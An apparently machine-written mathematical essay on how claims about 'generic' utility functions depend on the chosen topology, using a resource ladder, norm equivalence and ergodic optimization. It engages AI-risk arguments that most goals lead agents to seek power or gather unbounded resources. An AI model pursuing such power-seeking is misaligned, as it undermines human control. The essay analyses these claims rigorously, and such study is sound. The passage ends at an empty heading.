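# How claims about generic utility functions depend on the choice of topology

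## What "generic" means, and three ways for two goals to be close

In topology, a property is generic when the objects that have it form a large set, in a technical sense of "large" that dates to René Baire's 1899 doctoral thesis. Irrationality is a generic property of real numbers, because the rational numbers are negligible among the reals even though there are infinitely many of them. The term also applies to spaces of functions, including utility functions. A utility function is the standard formal representation of a goal, and it assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. One can then ask, for instance, whether a generic goal has a best outcome, or whether an agent with a generic goal would have reason to gather resources.

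Whether a set of utility functions is generic depends on which functions count as close to each other. With finitely many outcomes, the usual ways of measuring closeness all give the same generic sets, so the choice hardly matters. But with infinitely many outcomes, a set can be generic under one way of measuring closeness and negligible under another.

Arguments about AI risk often include a claim about "most goals". Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the usual argument and finds that it relies on a kind of single-minded agency that would make "most possible goals" very bad. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that many dangerous strategies are useful for "the vast majority of possible terminal goals". Terminal goals are those an agent pursues for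 their own sake. There are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" needs a standard of size. Researchers who have tried to supply one have mainly used counting or probability. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count the ways of reshuffling rewards among finitely many states, and *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosophical draft, treats an AI's desires as a random sample from all possible desires. Topology can also make "most" precise, though the published arguments generally do not use it. Closeness matters more directly in Grace's critique, which writes d for the distance between an AI's values and human ones, asks how large d can be before the result is a disaster, and concedes in a footnote that the space of values is "poorly specified".

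### Goals as points in a space

Most of what follows uses one example, in which the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and outcome n leaves the agent with n units of resources, such as money, energy or computing hardware. A goal u assigns each outcome n a number u(n) between 0 and 1. This restriction excludes only unbounded utility functions. Doubling every utility, or adding 5 to each, does not change what an agent prefers, so any bounded utility function can be scaled and shifted to fit the range.

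Some goals on the ladder are easy to describe. "At least ten units" has u(n) = 0 below rung 10 and u(n) = 1 from rung 10 upward, so an agent with this goal gains nothing from an eleventh unit. "The more the better" might have u(n) = 1 − 1/n, which gives utilities of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. A goal like this, in which every outcome has a better one, is called insatiable. Another goal might arbitrarily give 1 to even amounts and 0 to odd amounts. Nearly all the other goals follow no rule, because a goal here is any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the space of goals is the set of all such lists.

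Insatiable goals are a natural test case for terms like "generic" that describe how large a set of goals is. Grace mentions an easily satiable utility function as an exception to the rule that utility maximizers want to control everything, and *Instrumental Convergence* ties an AI's interest in an undivided universe to preferences "that aren't fundamentally satiable". It would be useful to know how large a share of goals is insatiable, but "how large" has more than one meaning.

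Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback, uses reward functions instead. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent adds these numbers up or averages them over time. On the ladder, the agent would collect r(n) at every moment it holds n units, so the whole route would count, not just the last rung. Using rewards changes what an agent does but not the definitions below, since a reward function is also a list of numbers, one for each state.

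### Large sets and small sets

If the ladder has a single rung, a goal is one number, and the space of goals is the interval from 0 to 1. This case is enough to illustrate every term.

A topology on a set specifies which of its subsets are open. Wilson, in *This Ain't No Meager Theorem*, gives the conditions: the whole set and the empty set are open, and so are the overlap of two open sets and the union of any number of open sets. In a space with a distance, a set is open when, for each point in the set, all sufficiently close points are also in the set. The other terms are defined using open sets.

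- The numbers strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 form an open set. Adding 0.6 itself spoils this, because 0.6 has neighbors just above it that lie outside.
- A set is dense when every non-empty open set contains a member of it. The rational numbers are dense in the interval.
- A set is nowhere dense when every non-empty open region contains a smaller open region that misses the set altogether. The set 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is nowhere dense, since even very close to 0 there are gaps between neighboring members.
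- A set is meager when it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, that is, when one can list those sets as a first, a second, a third and so on. The rational numbers are meager: one can list them, and each taken alone is nowhere dense.
- A set is residual when the points outside it form a meager set, and a property is generic when the things that have it form a residual set. The irrational numbers are residual.
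- A Baire space is one in which no non-empty open set is meager. The interval from 0 to 1 is a Baire space. The rational numbers are not, if one takes them as a space of their own with nothing in between.

The rational numbers are both dense and meager in the real line, so a negligible set can have members arbitrarily close to every real number. The word "generic" is meaningful only in a Baire space, and the rational numbers on their own do not form one. In the space of rational numbers alone, every set is both meager and residual, so every property and its opposite are generic.

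By the Baire category theorem, every complete metric space is a Baire space. A metric is a distance that is zero only between a point and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never shortened by a detour through a third point. The space is complete when every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Wilson states the theorem in an equivalent form, that the intersection of countably many dense open sets in such a space is dense. It follows that if each of countably many properties is generic, then having all of them is also generic, and at least one point has them all.

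Mathematicians often use the theorem to show that a strange object exists by showing that it is typical. In a classic example from Wilson's article, the distance between two continuous functions on an interval is the largest vertical gap between their graphs, and the functions that have no slope at any point are residual. The proof uses one collection of functions for each whole number n. A function belongs to the collection if it has some point from which the average slope to every point in the next stretch of length 1/n is between −n and n. Any function with a slope somewhere belongs to one of these collections. Each collection contains its own limits. Each is also nowhere dense, because a zigzag with slopes of 2n and −2n can stay inside a thin band around the graph of any member, which makes it close to that member but too steep everywhere to belong to the collection.

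If the horizontal axis is an amount of resources and the vertical axis is utility, the marginal utility of a generic continuous goal is undefined at every level of resources. Nobody would write down such a goal on purpose, which is a first reason for caution in moving from "generic" to "what one should expect to meet". The argument also depends on measuring distance by the largest vertical gap, which ignores steepness. Under a distance that included steepness, the zigzag would be far from the function it approximates.

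"Generic" also does not mean "has probability 1". Wilson constructs a residual set of numbers with total length zero. Wilson lists the rational numbers as a first, a second and so on, picks a whole number m, and surrounds the nth rational number with an open interval that reaches 1/2^(n+m) to each side. The union of these intervals is open and dense, because it contains every rational number, but its total length is at most 2/2^m. The numbers that lie in this union for every m form a residual set, because they are the points common to countably many dense open sets. The total length of this set is at most 2/2^m for every m, so it is zero. A number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 therefore has probability zero of landing in this generic set. Showing that a property of goals is generic therefore does not show that it is likely under any particular way of drawing goals at random.

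### Three notions of closeness

On the full ladder, with infinitely many rungs, there is more than one sensible account of when two goals u and v are close.

In the pointwise topology, which textbooks usually call the product topology, goals are close when they nearly agree on finitely many chosen outcomes. We can define a neighborhood of v by choosing finitely many rungs, say 1 to 100, and a tolerance, say 0.01. The neighborhood contains every goal that stays within 0.01 of v on those hundred rungs, whatever its values on the others. We can choose more rungs or a smaller tolerance, but infinitely many rungs always remain unconstrained.

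In the uniform topology, goals are close when they nearly agree on all outcomes at once. The distance is

sup over n of |u(n) − v(n)|,

where "sup", short for supremum, is the largest value if there is one and otherwise the smallest number that no value exceeds. A neighborhood with tolerance 0.01 now contains only goals that stay within 0.01 of v all the way up.

The weighted distance multiplies each disagreement by a positive weight w(n) before taking the largest:

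sup over n of w(n)|u(n) − v(n)|.

With w(n) = 1/n, a disagreement at rung 1,000 counts a thousandth as much as the same disagreement at rung 1. The weights need an upper bound, or some pairs of goals would be infinitely far apart.

The university lecture notes *Section 20. The Metric Topology* contain theorems showing that every set open in the pointwise topology is also open in the uniform one, that the reverse fails with infinitely many rungs, and that the weights 1/n give exactly the pointwise topology. A companion set of slides, *Introduction to Topology*, spells out the proof of the last result. From rung N upward, a weighted disagreement cannot exceed 1/N, so for large enough N, bringing the whole distance below a given tolerance only requires controlling the finitely many rungs below N, as pointwise closeness does. The same reasoning works for any weights that shrink toward 0. Weights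 that stay above some fixed positive number give the uniform topology instead. Other weights give topologies in between. For example, with weight 1 on even rungs and 1/n on odd ones, two close goals must nearly agree on every even rung but only on finitely many odd ones.

A single sequence of goals separates these notions. Let v be "at least ten units". For each k from 10 upward, let goal k agree with v up to rung k and differ from it by 1 on every higher rung. In words, goal k is "at least ten units, but no more than k". Its distance from v depends on the measure:

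| k | Largest difference | Weighted, w(n) = 1/n | Weighted, w(n) = 1/2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | about 0.09 | about 0.0005 |
| 100 | 1 | about 0.01 | about 4 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 0.001 | about 5 × 10⁻³⁰² |

The sequence converges to v pointwise, because on any finite set of rungs, goal k agrees exactly with v once k is past the highest rung in the set. It does not converge uniformly, because every goal in the sequence is at uniform distance 1 from v, the greatest distance possible between two goals with utilities between 0 and 1. The weighted distance from goal k to v is the largest weight above rung k, so it tends to zero if and only if the weights do.

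Conrad proves in *Equivalence of Norms* that two distances on a set have the same open sets exactly when the same sequences converge under both, to the same limits. One sequence that converges under the weights 1/n but not uniformly is therefore enough to show that the topologies differ.

Suppose the designers intended the goal "at least ten units" and the AI has goal 1,000. Grace's d is then either 0.001 or 1, and neither figure is a mistake. The weights 1/n and 1/2^n, in the last two columns of the table, give the same topology, although the distances they assign to the same pair of goals can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A topology determines which goals a sequence approaches, but not how far apart two given goals are. Asking whether an AI's goal lies within a safe distance of the intended one therefore requires choosing a specific distance function.

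A set is generic if it contains the intersection of some countable family of dense open sets. The uniform topology has extra open sets, so it is easier for a set to be open but harder for it to be dense, because a dense set must meet every non-empty open set. Adding open sets can therefore make a generic set non-generic or a non-generic set generic. For the insatiable goals, switching from one topology to the other completely reverses the result.

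"Generic" has content in both topologies, so the disagreement can't be resolved by dismissing one of them as defective. This follows from the Baire category theorem, which applies because the space of goals is complete under both the uniform distance and a weighted distance. To see that it is complete, take a sequence of goals that is Cauchy in either distance, meaning that its terms get arbitrarily close to one another. The utilities at each rung then form a Cauchy sequence too, so they converge to a limit between 0 and 1. The list of these limits is itself a goal, and the original sequence converges to it in the same distance.

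### Why the problem is absent with finitely many outcomes

If the ladder stops at rung n, a goal is a list of n numbers. The usual distances between such lists come from norms, which measure the size of a difference. Only a zero difference has size zero, doubling a difference doubles its size, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Examples include the largest absolute difference, the average absolute difference, the Euclidean length, and the weighted maximum, which *Compact Sets and Finite-Dimensional Spaces* defines for any choice of positive weights.

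Conrad calls two norms equivalent when they have the same open sets, and shows that over the real numbers this happens exactly when each norm is at most a constant multiple of the other. On a finite-dimensional space, all norms are equivalent. Dense, nowhere dense, meager and residual sets are defined using only open sets, so a property of goals that is generic under one norm is then generic under every other. Convergence and completeness also carry over, according to *Math 55a*, a Harvard course page. Turner and colleagues work with finitely many states, so a topological reading of "most reward functions" in their setting would not depend on the choice of topology, as long as the topology came from a norm.

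For the average and the largest difference, the constants are easy to find. Over n outcomes,

average difference ≤ largest difference ≤ n × average difference.

The left-hand inequality holds because an average never exceeds the largest of the numbers averaged. The right-hand one holds because n times the average is the sum of all the differences, and a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as any one of them. The factor n can't be made smaller, because two goals that differ by 1 on a single rung and agree on all the others have a largest difference of 1 and an average difference of 1/n. *Introduction to Topology* similarly compares the largest difference with the Euclidean length, where the factor is the square root of n.

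Johnson (2012), in *Notes on the equivalence of norms*, proves the general theorem by comparing any norm with the sum of the absolute differences. Both scale in the same way, so it is enough to consider differences for which that sum is 1. The proof uses finite dimension to show that these differences form a compact set. A continuous function on a compact set attains a smallest and a largest value. The norm is continuous, and its smallest value on this set is positive because only a zero difference has size 0. The ratio between the two norms therefore lies between two positive, finite constants.

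On the infinite ladder, the norm need not attain its smallest value. The differences between goal k and "at least ten units" all have a largest value of 1, but their weighted sizes are 1/11, 1/12, 1/13 and so on, approaching 0 without reaching it. On a ladder with N rungs, the sequence ends at goal N, which is identical to "at least ten units", and every earlier goal is at a weighted distance of at least 1/N from it.

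The theorem covers only topologies that come from norms. *Section 20. The Metric Topology* includes one that does not, in which the distance between any two different points is 1. Under this distance every set is open, only the empty set is meager, and a property is generic only if every point has it. It therefore disagrees with the ordinary topology about which properties are generic, even on a ladder with a single rung. On a finite ladder, the standard ways of comparing goals number by number agree about what is generic, but a very different notion of closeness can still conflict with them.

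Even where the theorem applies, the constant can be large, and no single constant works for every number of outcomes n. With a hundred outcomes, the worst disagreement between two goals can be a hundred times the average one. With a million outcomes, two goals can differ by one part in a million on average and still assign opposite extremes, 0 and 1, to the same outcome. A developer who had checked that an AI's goal matched the intended one on average would therefore learn very little about the worst case from the equivalence of norms. Conrad's example for functions on the interval from 0 to 1 is the limiting form of the same problem. A triangular spike of height 1 over the stretch from 0 to 1/n always has a maximum of 1, but its average, 1/(2n), falls to zero as n grows.

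## One set of goals that is generic in one topology and negligible in another

A goal on the infinite ladder is insatiable if its utilities never reach their supremum. One example is "the more the better", with u(n) = 1 − 1/n. The insatiable goals are residual in the pointwise topology and nowhere dense in the uniform topology. A generic goal has no best outcome in the pointwise topology and exactly one in the uniform topology. The proofs need little beyond the definitions.

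### Pointwise closeness: B is residual

For each whole number k, let H(k) be the set of goals that give at least one outcome a utility above 1 − 1/k. For each rung n, let L(n) be the set of goals that give rung n a utility below 1.

H(k) is open. Suppose u gives rung 7 a utility of 0.95. Then u is in H(10), where the threshold is 0.9. Every goal that differs from u by less than 0.05 on rung 7 is also in H(10), and these goals form a pointwise neighborhood of u. The same reasoning works for any k and any rung.

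H(k) is also dense, because a pointwise neighborhood restricts only finitely many rungs. If we take any goal in the neighborhood and change its utility to 1 at an unrestricted rung, the new goal is still in the neighborhood and belongs to H(k).

L(n) is open for the same reason as H(k). It is dense because lowering u(n) by an arbitrarily small amount moves a goal with u(n) = 1 into L(n).

A goal in every H(k) has utilities arbitrarily close to 1, and a goal in every L(n) never has a utility of exactly 1. A goal in all of these sets is therefore insatiable. This means B contains the intersection of these countably many dense open sets, so B is residual.

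The proof also shows that a generic goal has supremum exactly 1, so a goal whose utilities rise toward 1/2 without reaching it is insatiable but atypical. A generic goal's utilities also come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often, because for any k and N, the goals with a utility below 1/k somewhere beyond rung N form a dense open set, and so do the goals with a utility above 1 − 1/k there.

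"The more the better" thus describes a generic insatiable goal poorly. Goals whose utility never falls as the amount grows are nowhere dense in the pointwise topology, because one can always make utility drop between two amounts whose utilities are unrestricted. They are also nowhere dense in the uniform topology, because their utility levels off, so a tiny change at large enough amounts creates a drop. An agent with a generic insatiable goal would often prefer n units to n + 1. It would still have reason to seek ever larger amounts, because for every n, some larger amount has higher utility than every amount up to n.

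### Uniform closeness: B is nowhere dense

Let M be the set of goals u that have one best outcome by a clear margin, meaning that there is a rung n and a positive number δ such that u(n) ≥ u(m) + δ for every other rung m. No goal in M is insatiable.

M is open in the uniform topology. If u has margin δ and v is within δ/3 of u on every rung, then moving from u to v lowers the value of the best rung by at most δ/3 and raises the value of any other rung by at most δ/3. This leaves v with a margin of at least δ/3, so v is also in M.

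M is also dense. Take any goal u with supremum s, and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Choose a rung n with u(n) ≥ s − ε/4. Raise the utility of rung n by ε/2, capping it at 1, and lower every other utility by ε/2, stopping at 0. The new goal differs from u by at most ε/2. Rung n now has a utility of at least min(1, s + ε/4), and every other rung has a utility of at most max(0, s − ε/2), so the utility of rung n exceeds all others by at least ε/4.

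Any open region therefore contains a member of M, and that member is surrounded by a smaller open region containing only goals in M. The smaller region contains no goals in B, so B is nowhere dense.

Changing "the more the better" by 0.02 is enough to give it a single best outcome. We raise rung 100 from 0.99 to 1 and lower every other outcome by 0.02, stopping at 0. Every other outcome, including every higher rung, is then at most 0.98, so rung 100 stays the single best outcome in every goal that differs from this new one by less than 0.01.

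Even arbitrarily small uniform changes can make some satiable goals insatiable. "At least ten units" gives a utility of 1 to every rung n from 10 upward. Subtracting 0.01/n from each of those utilities changes each by at most 0.001 and makes the goal insatiable. "At least ten units" therefore lies on the boundary of B, although a cautious designer might choose it. "Exactly ten units", which gives 1 to rung 10 and 0 to all the others, keeps its best outcome under any uniform change smaller than 1/2. In general, a goal stays satiable under all sufficiently small uniform changes exactly when its best utility is greater than the supremum of its utilities from some rung onward.

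Optimization theory has many published results similar to the uniform half of this one. In *Generic variational principles for supinf problems with constraints*, Gaumont, Kamburova and Revalski (2026) study games in which a leader chooses first and a follower then responds. They perturb the payoff by adding bounded continuous functions and measure each perturbation by its largest absolute value. Under suitable conditions, most perturbations in Baire's sense give a problem that has exactly one solution and is well-posed, which roughly means that nearly optimal choices lie near the optimal one. They also cite many similar theorems for ordinary optimization by a single agent, and the ladder is about the simplest case to which such a theorem could apply.

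### Which weights make the difference

Under a weighted distance, whether B is generic or negligible depends only on the infimum of the weights, which is the largest number that no weight falls below.

- If the weights have infimum 0, then B is residual.
- If every weight is at least some positive number c, then B is nowhere dense.

Weights of at least c give the uniform topology, so the uniform proof applies unchanged.

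Now suppose the infimum is 0. The pointwise proof still works, with small adjustments. If u(7) = 0.95, then any goal at a weighted distance of less than 0.05 × w(7) from u differs from it by less than 0.05 on rung 7, so H(10) is still open. H(k) is dense because, for any tolerance ε, some rung has weight below ε, and changing that rung's utility to 1 moves the goal by less than ε. Similar adjustments work for L(n). The space of goals is complete under any such distance, so residual sets are dense here too, by the Baire category theorem.

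B can be residual even if the weights do not tend to 0. Suppose rung n has weight 1/n when n is a power of ten and weight 1 otherwise. Two close goals must then nearly agree on almost the whole ladder, but B is still residual, because the light rungs, though increasingly sparse, leave room for a better outcome. A choice of weights can rule out generic insatiability only if every rung's weight stays above a fixed positive level.

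Weights that do tend to 0 give the pointwise topology. Because utilities are bounded, disagreements far up the ladder then count for almost nothing. Conversely, two goals agree to within t on finitely many chosen rungs whenever their weighted distance is below t times the smallest weight among those rungs. For unbounded utilities, capping each disagreement at 1 restores the bound. *Arbitrary products* (Khatchatourian, 2018) does this for the weights 1/n, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Fréchet metric* has a version that adds up the disagreements with weights 1/2^n instead of taking the largest.

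With weights w(n) = 0.9^n, differences at high rungs barely affect the weighted distance. Suppose two goals agree up to rung 100, and beyond it one gives every outcome 0 and the other gives every outcome 1. Their weighted distance is 0.9^101, or about 0.00002, while their uniform distance is 1. Every goal therefore has an insatiable goal close to it in weighted distance. For example, "exactly ten units" becomes insatiable if the utility of rung 10 is lowered to 0.99999 and each rung n beyond 100 gets a utility of 1 − 1/n. This changes the goal by a weighted distance of less than 0.00003.

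### How extra open sets can make a large set small

The extra open sets of the uniform topology make it easier for a set to be open and harder for it to be dense. The sets in the two proofs show both effects. (For H(k), take k to be at least 2.)

| Set of goals | Pointwise topology | Uniform topology |
|---|---|---|
| H(k): some outcome above 1 − 1/k | open and dense | open, not dense |
| L(n): outcome n below 1 | open and dense | open and dense |
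| M: one best outcome by a clear margin | dense, not open | open and dense |

H(k) is no longer dense in the uniform topology, because a dense set must meet every open set and the uniform topology has more of them. For example, the goals less than 0.1 away from the constant goal 0.2 form an open set that misses H(2), since their utilities are all below 0.5. The change also makes M open. Every pointwise neighborhood of "exactly ten units" contains insatiable goals, because it leaves infinitely many rungs unrestricted, but a small enough uniform neighborhood contains none. B is large when the H(k) are dense and small when M is open, and the change of topology affects both conditions.

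The answer changes again in the box topology, which has even more open sets than the uniform topology (*Section 20. The Metric Topology*). A neighborhood in the box topology can have a different tolerance on every rung, and these tolerances can shrink arbitrarily fast. One neighborhood of "the more the better" has a tolerance of 1/(4n²) on rung n. Consecutive utilities of "the more the better" differ by 1/(n(n + 1)), more than the two tolerances combined, so every goal in this neighborhood still rises at each step and is insatiable. B therefore contains a non-empty open set in the box topology. M is still open there, so the satiable goals contain one too.

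The space is also a Baire space in the box topology. Given countably many dense open sets, we can choose nested closed boxes so that the nth box lies inside the nth set. On each rung the closed intervals share a point, and together these points form a goal that lies in all the dense sets. B is therefore neither residual nor meager. The uniform topology has more open sets than the pointwise topology, and the box topology has more still. B is generic in the pointwise topology, negligible in the uniform topology, and neither in the box topology.

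The same sensitivity to topology occurs in spaces that were not built to illustrate it. *On typical properties of Hilbert space operators* (Eisner and Mátrai, 2010) studies contractions, which are linear maps that never lengthen a vector, on an infinite-dimensional space. In the weak topology, a typical contraction is unitary, meaning that it preserves lengths and is invertible. In the strong topology, which has more open sets, a typical contraction is a shift operator up to a change of coordinates. This operator sends some nonzero vectors to zero, which a unitary map never does, so the contractions typical in one topology are atypical in the other. In the norm topology, the counterpart of uniform closeness, Eisner and Mátrai find no comparable typical structure, because many different properties hold on sets that are not meager. This resembles what happens to B in the box topology.

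Changing the topology does not always change which sets are generic, though. Grivaux, Matheron and Menet (2022), in *Generic properties of ℓ_p-contractions and similar operator topologies*, prove that two topologies with the same dense sets also have the same residual sets. In one of their examples, making the irrational numbers an open subset of the real line leaves the meager sets unchanged. The result does not apply to the pointwise and uniform topologies on the ladder, because their dense sets differ. The goals that give 0 to every outcome from some rung onward are dense in the pointwise topology but not in the uniform one, since none of them is within 1/2 of the constant goal 1.

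Grivaux and colleagues return to contractions on spaces of sequences in which the pth powers of the entries have a finite sum, where p = 2 gives the Hilbert space of the earlier work. For real sequences with p = 3 or p = 3/2, all topologies between the weak topology and a strengthened version of the strong topology have the same residual sets. They consider none of the usual topologies clearly more natural than the others. I would not guess in advance whether a claim about generic objects still holds under a different topology, since changing p from 2 to 3 is enough to alter the answer.

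### Bounded and unbounded utilities

The range from 0 to 1 excludes goals such as u(n) = n. An agent that maximizes the expected value of this utility would give up a guaranteed million units for a one-in-a-million chance of getting two trillion. A bounded utility limits how much a small chance can be worth, so it would be useful to know whether typical utilities are bounded or unbounded.

Suppose the space now contains every assignment of real numbers to the rungs. In the pointwise topology, the utilities with some value above k form an open set, by the same argument as for H(k). This set is dense because one can put the value k + 1 on an unrestricted rung. Any utility that lies in this set for every k is unbounded, so the unbounded utilities are residual and the bounded ones are meager. A residual set here cannot also be meager, because the space of all real-valued functions on any set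 is a Baire space in the pointwise topology, as Lutzer and McCoy (1980) note in *Category in function spaces, I*.

The uniform distance is capped at 1 because u(n) = n is infinitely far from the constant utility 0. The cap doesn't change the open sets. If u never exceeds M in absolute value and v is within 1/2 of u everywhere, then v never exceeds M + 1/2 in absolute value, so the bounded utilities form an open set. If u is unbounded and v is within 1/2 of it everywhere, then v is also unbounded, so the unbounded utilities form an open set. Each set is the complement of the other, so both are also closed. Bell (2014), in *The uniform metric on product spaces*, proves that the set of bounded functions is closed for any set of outcomes, and that the capped distance is complete.

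This space is complete, so by the Baire category theorem no non-empty open set is meager. The bounded utilities and the unbounded ones both form non-empty open sets, so neither kind is meager and neither is generic. The change of topology therefore affects the bounded utilities differently from the insatiable goals, which went from generic to negligible. The bounded utilities were negligible and are now neither. The uniform topology separates bounded utilities from unbounded ones, so no sequence of bounded utilities converges to an unbounded one. For example, the utilities that equal n up to rung k and stay at k afterward converge to u(n) = n pointwise, but each is at the maximum capped distance of 1 from it.

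Rescaling utilities leaves the agents' preferences unchanged, but it can affect whether "generic" has content. If we rescale every bounded utility to the range from 0 to 1, the pointwise topology gives a Baire space. If we keep all the bounded utilities at their original scales, the utilities with values between −k and k form a nowhere dense set for each positive integer k. The union of these sets is the whole space, so the space is meager in itself and every claim about generic utilities in it is vacuously true.

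### Continuous goals

If resources come in continuous amounts, an outcome is a number x between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of some total, and it is natural to consider only continuous utility functions. The space of these functions is not a Baire space in the pointwise topology.

Lutzer and McCoy prove this for real-valued continuous functions with the same sets as before. For each k, the functions with some value above k form an open set, which is dense because one can add a narrow spike between the finitely many restricted points. But every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded, so none belongs to this set for every k. The functions that never exceed a given k form a nowhere dense set, and countably many of these sets cover the whole space. Every set of functions is therefore both meager and residual, as in the space of rational numbers. "A generic continuous goal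 is insatiable" and "a generic continuous goal has a best outcome" are both true in this space, although a continuous utility on a closed interval always has a best outcome.

That proof fails when utilities are restricted to values from 0 to 1, but the space is still not a Baire space. Osipov and Pytkeev (2022), in *Baire property of spaces of [0, 1]-valued continuous functions* give a condition for such a space to be a Baire space, and their argument that the condition is necessary is simple on the interval. Pair 1/2 with 1/3, 1/4 with 1/5, 1/6 with 1/7, and so on. For each m, consider the utilities whose value at the larger point exceeds their value at the smaller point by more than 1/2 in some pair after the mth. These utilities form an open set. The set is dense because restricting values at finitely many points leaves some later pair unrestricted, and a continuous utility can take the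 value 1 at the larger point of that pair and 0 at the smaller.

A utility that belonged to this set for every m would drop by more than 1/2 infinitely often, at points ever closer to 0, which no continuous utility can do. The intersection of these dense open sets is therefore empty, so the space is meager in itself.

The same problem arises beyond a single interval. *Countable dense homogeneity of function spaces* (2019) states that the real-valued continuous functions on a space can form a Baire space under the pointwise topology only if every compact subset of the space is finite. Krupski, Kucharski and Marciszewski (2024), in *Characterizing function spaces which have the property (B) of Banakh*, recall a theorem that these function spaces are either Baire spaces or meager in themselves. To speak of generic continuous goals on a space with an infinite compact subset, one therefore has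 to give up either pointwise closeness or the restriction to continuous functions. The usual remedy is to measure distance by the largest vertical gap between two functions, which makes the space complete, or to use a stricter distance such as the Lipschitz norm, which also counts differences in slope.

### If the number of outcomes is finite

One might object that real resources are finite. If an agent can never hold more than N units, the ladder ends at rung N, every goal has a best outcome, and B is empty. An empty set is not generic under any norm, so the theorem, as a statement about B, does not apply to a finite world.

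A quantitative version does apply to a finite ladder, where the question is how small a change can move a goal's best outcome beyond rung n. Under a weighted distance, every goal lies within w(m) of a goal whose single best outcome is rung m. Raising rung m's utility to 1, and very slightly lowering any other rung whose utility is 1, produces such a goal. With the weights 0.9^n and a ladder of 1,000 rungs, every goal therefore lies within about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of one whose best outcome is the top rung. Under the uniform distance, if the best of the first n rungs leads every rung above them by at least g, no change smaller than g/2 can move the best outcome beyond rung n, however long the ladder is.

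"Exactly ten units" has the largest possible lead, g = 1. The cheapest way to bring rung m level with rung 10 is to lower one and raise the other until they meet, with each movement costing the same. The resulting distance is w(10)w(m)/(w(10) + w(m)), which gives the following values:

| Rung m | Largest difference | Weighted, w(n) = 1/n | Weighted, w(n) = 0.9^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | about 0.03 | about 0.09 |
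| 100 | 0.5 | about 0.009 | about 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | about 0.001 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

The infinite theorem describes the limit of this table as the ladder grows. The finite version is arguably more useful, because it shows how quickly each distance approaches that limit. It also shows that two goals a small weighted distance apart can lead to very different choices. An agent that could reach any of the 1,000 rungs would abandon rung 10 for rung 1,000 after its goal changed by a weighted distance only slightly larger than 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and it would lose all the value it could have had under the original goal, a loss usually called regret. Weights that fall this fast make sense if the high rungs are out of reach, but they understate the difference between the two goals for an agent that can choose its rung.

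Satiable goals are not necessarily safe. An agent whose goal is "exactly a trillion units" would have to gather a trillion units to reach its best outcome. A uniformly generic goal has a best outcome, but being generic doesn't determine where on the ladder that outcome lies, so the uniform topology gives no reason to expect modest goals. For any n, the goals with a clear best outcome beyond rung n contain a non-empty open set, and so do those with a clear best outcome at or below it. Even an agent that wants only "at least ten units" might gather more if it were unsure how many it had or feared losing some.

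The formal results on power-seeking concern only satiable goals, because every reward function has an optimal policy in the setting of Turner and colleagues, which has finitely many states and discounted rewards. They nevertheless aim to show that most reward functions favor keeping options open, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent chooses between going left and going right, and the right-hand part of the environment contains a copy of the left-hand part and more. Going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left, and the policies that go right are power-seeking in the paper's formal sense.

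## What the generic reward function favors in the long run

The ladder is a toy example, but the same kind of reversal occurs in ergodic optimization, a branch of dynamical systems theory. Bochi's *Ergodic optimization of Birkhoff averages and Lyapunov exponents* (2017) describes the field as the study of the extreme values that long-run quantities can take and the behavior that attains them. For three decades, the field's main open problem has been to determine what a typical reward function favors.

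Suppose a system changes state by a fixed rule T. From state x it goes to T(x), then to T(T(x)), and so on, and this sequence is the orbit of x. The question is which orbit has the highest long-run average reward under a given reward function f. In reinforcement learning terms, only one action is available in each state, so the only choice is where to start. T must be continuous, and the space of states must be a compact metric space, such as a circle.

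An invariant measure describes a possible long-run behavior. It assigns each region of states a share of time, and these shares stay the same when every state moves one step forward. A maximizing measure is an invariant measure with the highest average reward, and at least one exists when f is continuous. A periodic orbit is a finite cycle of states, and its invariant measure gives each of its N states a share of 1/N. A measure has full support if every non-empty open region gets a positive share.

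### The doubling map

The standard example is the doubling map on a circle of circumference 1. It sends x to 2x mod 1, doubling x and dropping the whole-number part. In binary, the map deletes the first digit after the point, so numbers with repeating digits have periodic orbits. For example, 1/15, which is 0.00010001... in binary, moves to 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15 and then back to 1/15.

Two of the first examples in the survey *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems* (Jenkinson, 2017) are the rewards cos(2πx) and sin(2πx) under the doubling map, which sends x to 2x mod 1. The best orbit for the cosine stays at 0, where the reward reaches its peak of 1. The sine peaks at 1/4, but from there the system moves to 1/2 and then to 0, where it stays with a reward of 0. The best orbit for the sine is the cycle through 1/15, with successive rewards of about 0.41, 0.74, 0.99 and −0.21.

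| Long-run behavior | Average of cos(2πx) | Average of sin(2πx) |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle 1/3, 2/3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Cycle 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | −0.17 | 0.44 |
| Cycle 1/15, 2/15, 4/15, 8/15 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Cycle 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31, 16/31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Spreading evenly over the circle | 0 | 0 |

The last row is what happens from almost every starting point. It has full support, and both rewards rank it below the best cycle.

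These two rewards belong to the family cos(2π(x − t)), with t = 0 for the cosine and t = 1/4 for the sine. Bousch proved that every reward in the family has exactly one maximizing measure, and that for almost every t it is a periodic orbit, as Gao, Shen and Zhang (2025) recall in *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map*. Numerical experiments by Hunt and Ott in the 1990s suggested that periodic orbits are typically best in other chaotic systems too. According to *Typical periodic optimization for dynamical systems* (Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026), Hunt and Ott conjectured that this is true in the sense of probability, and Yuan and Hunt then proposed a topological version.

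### Two theorems with opposite answers

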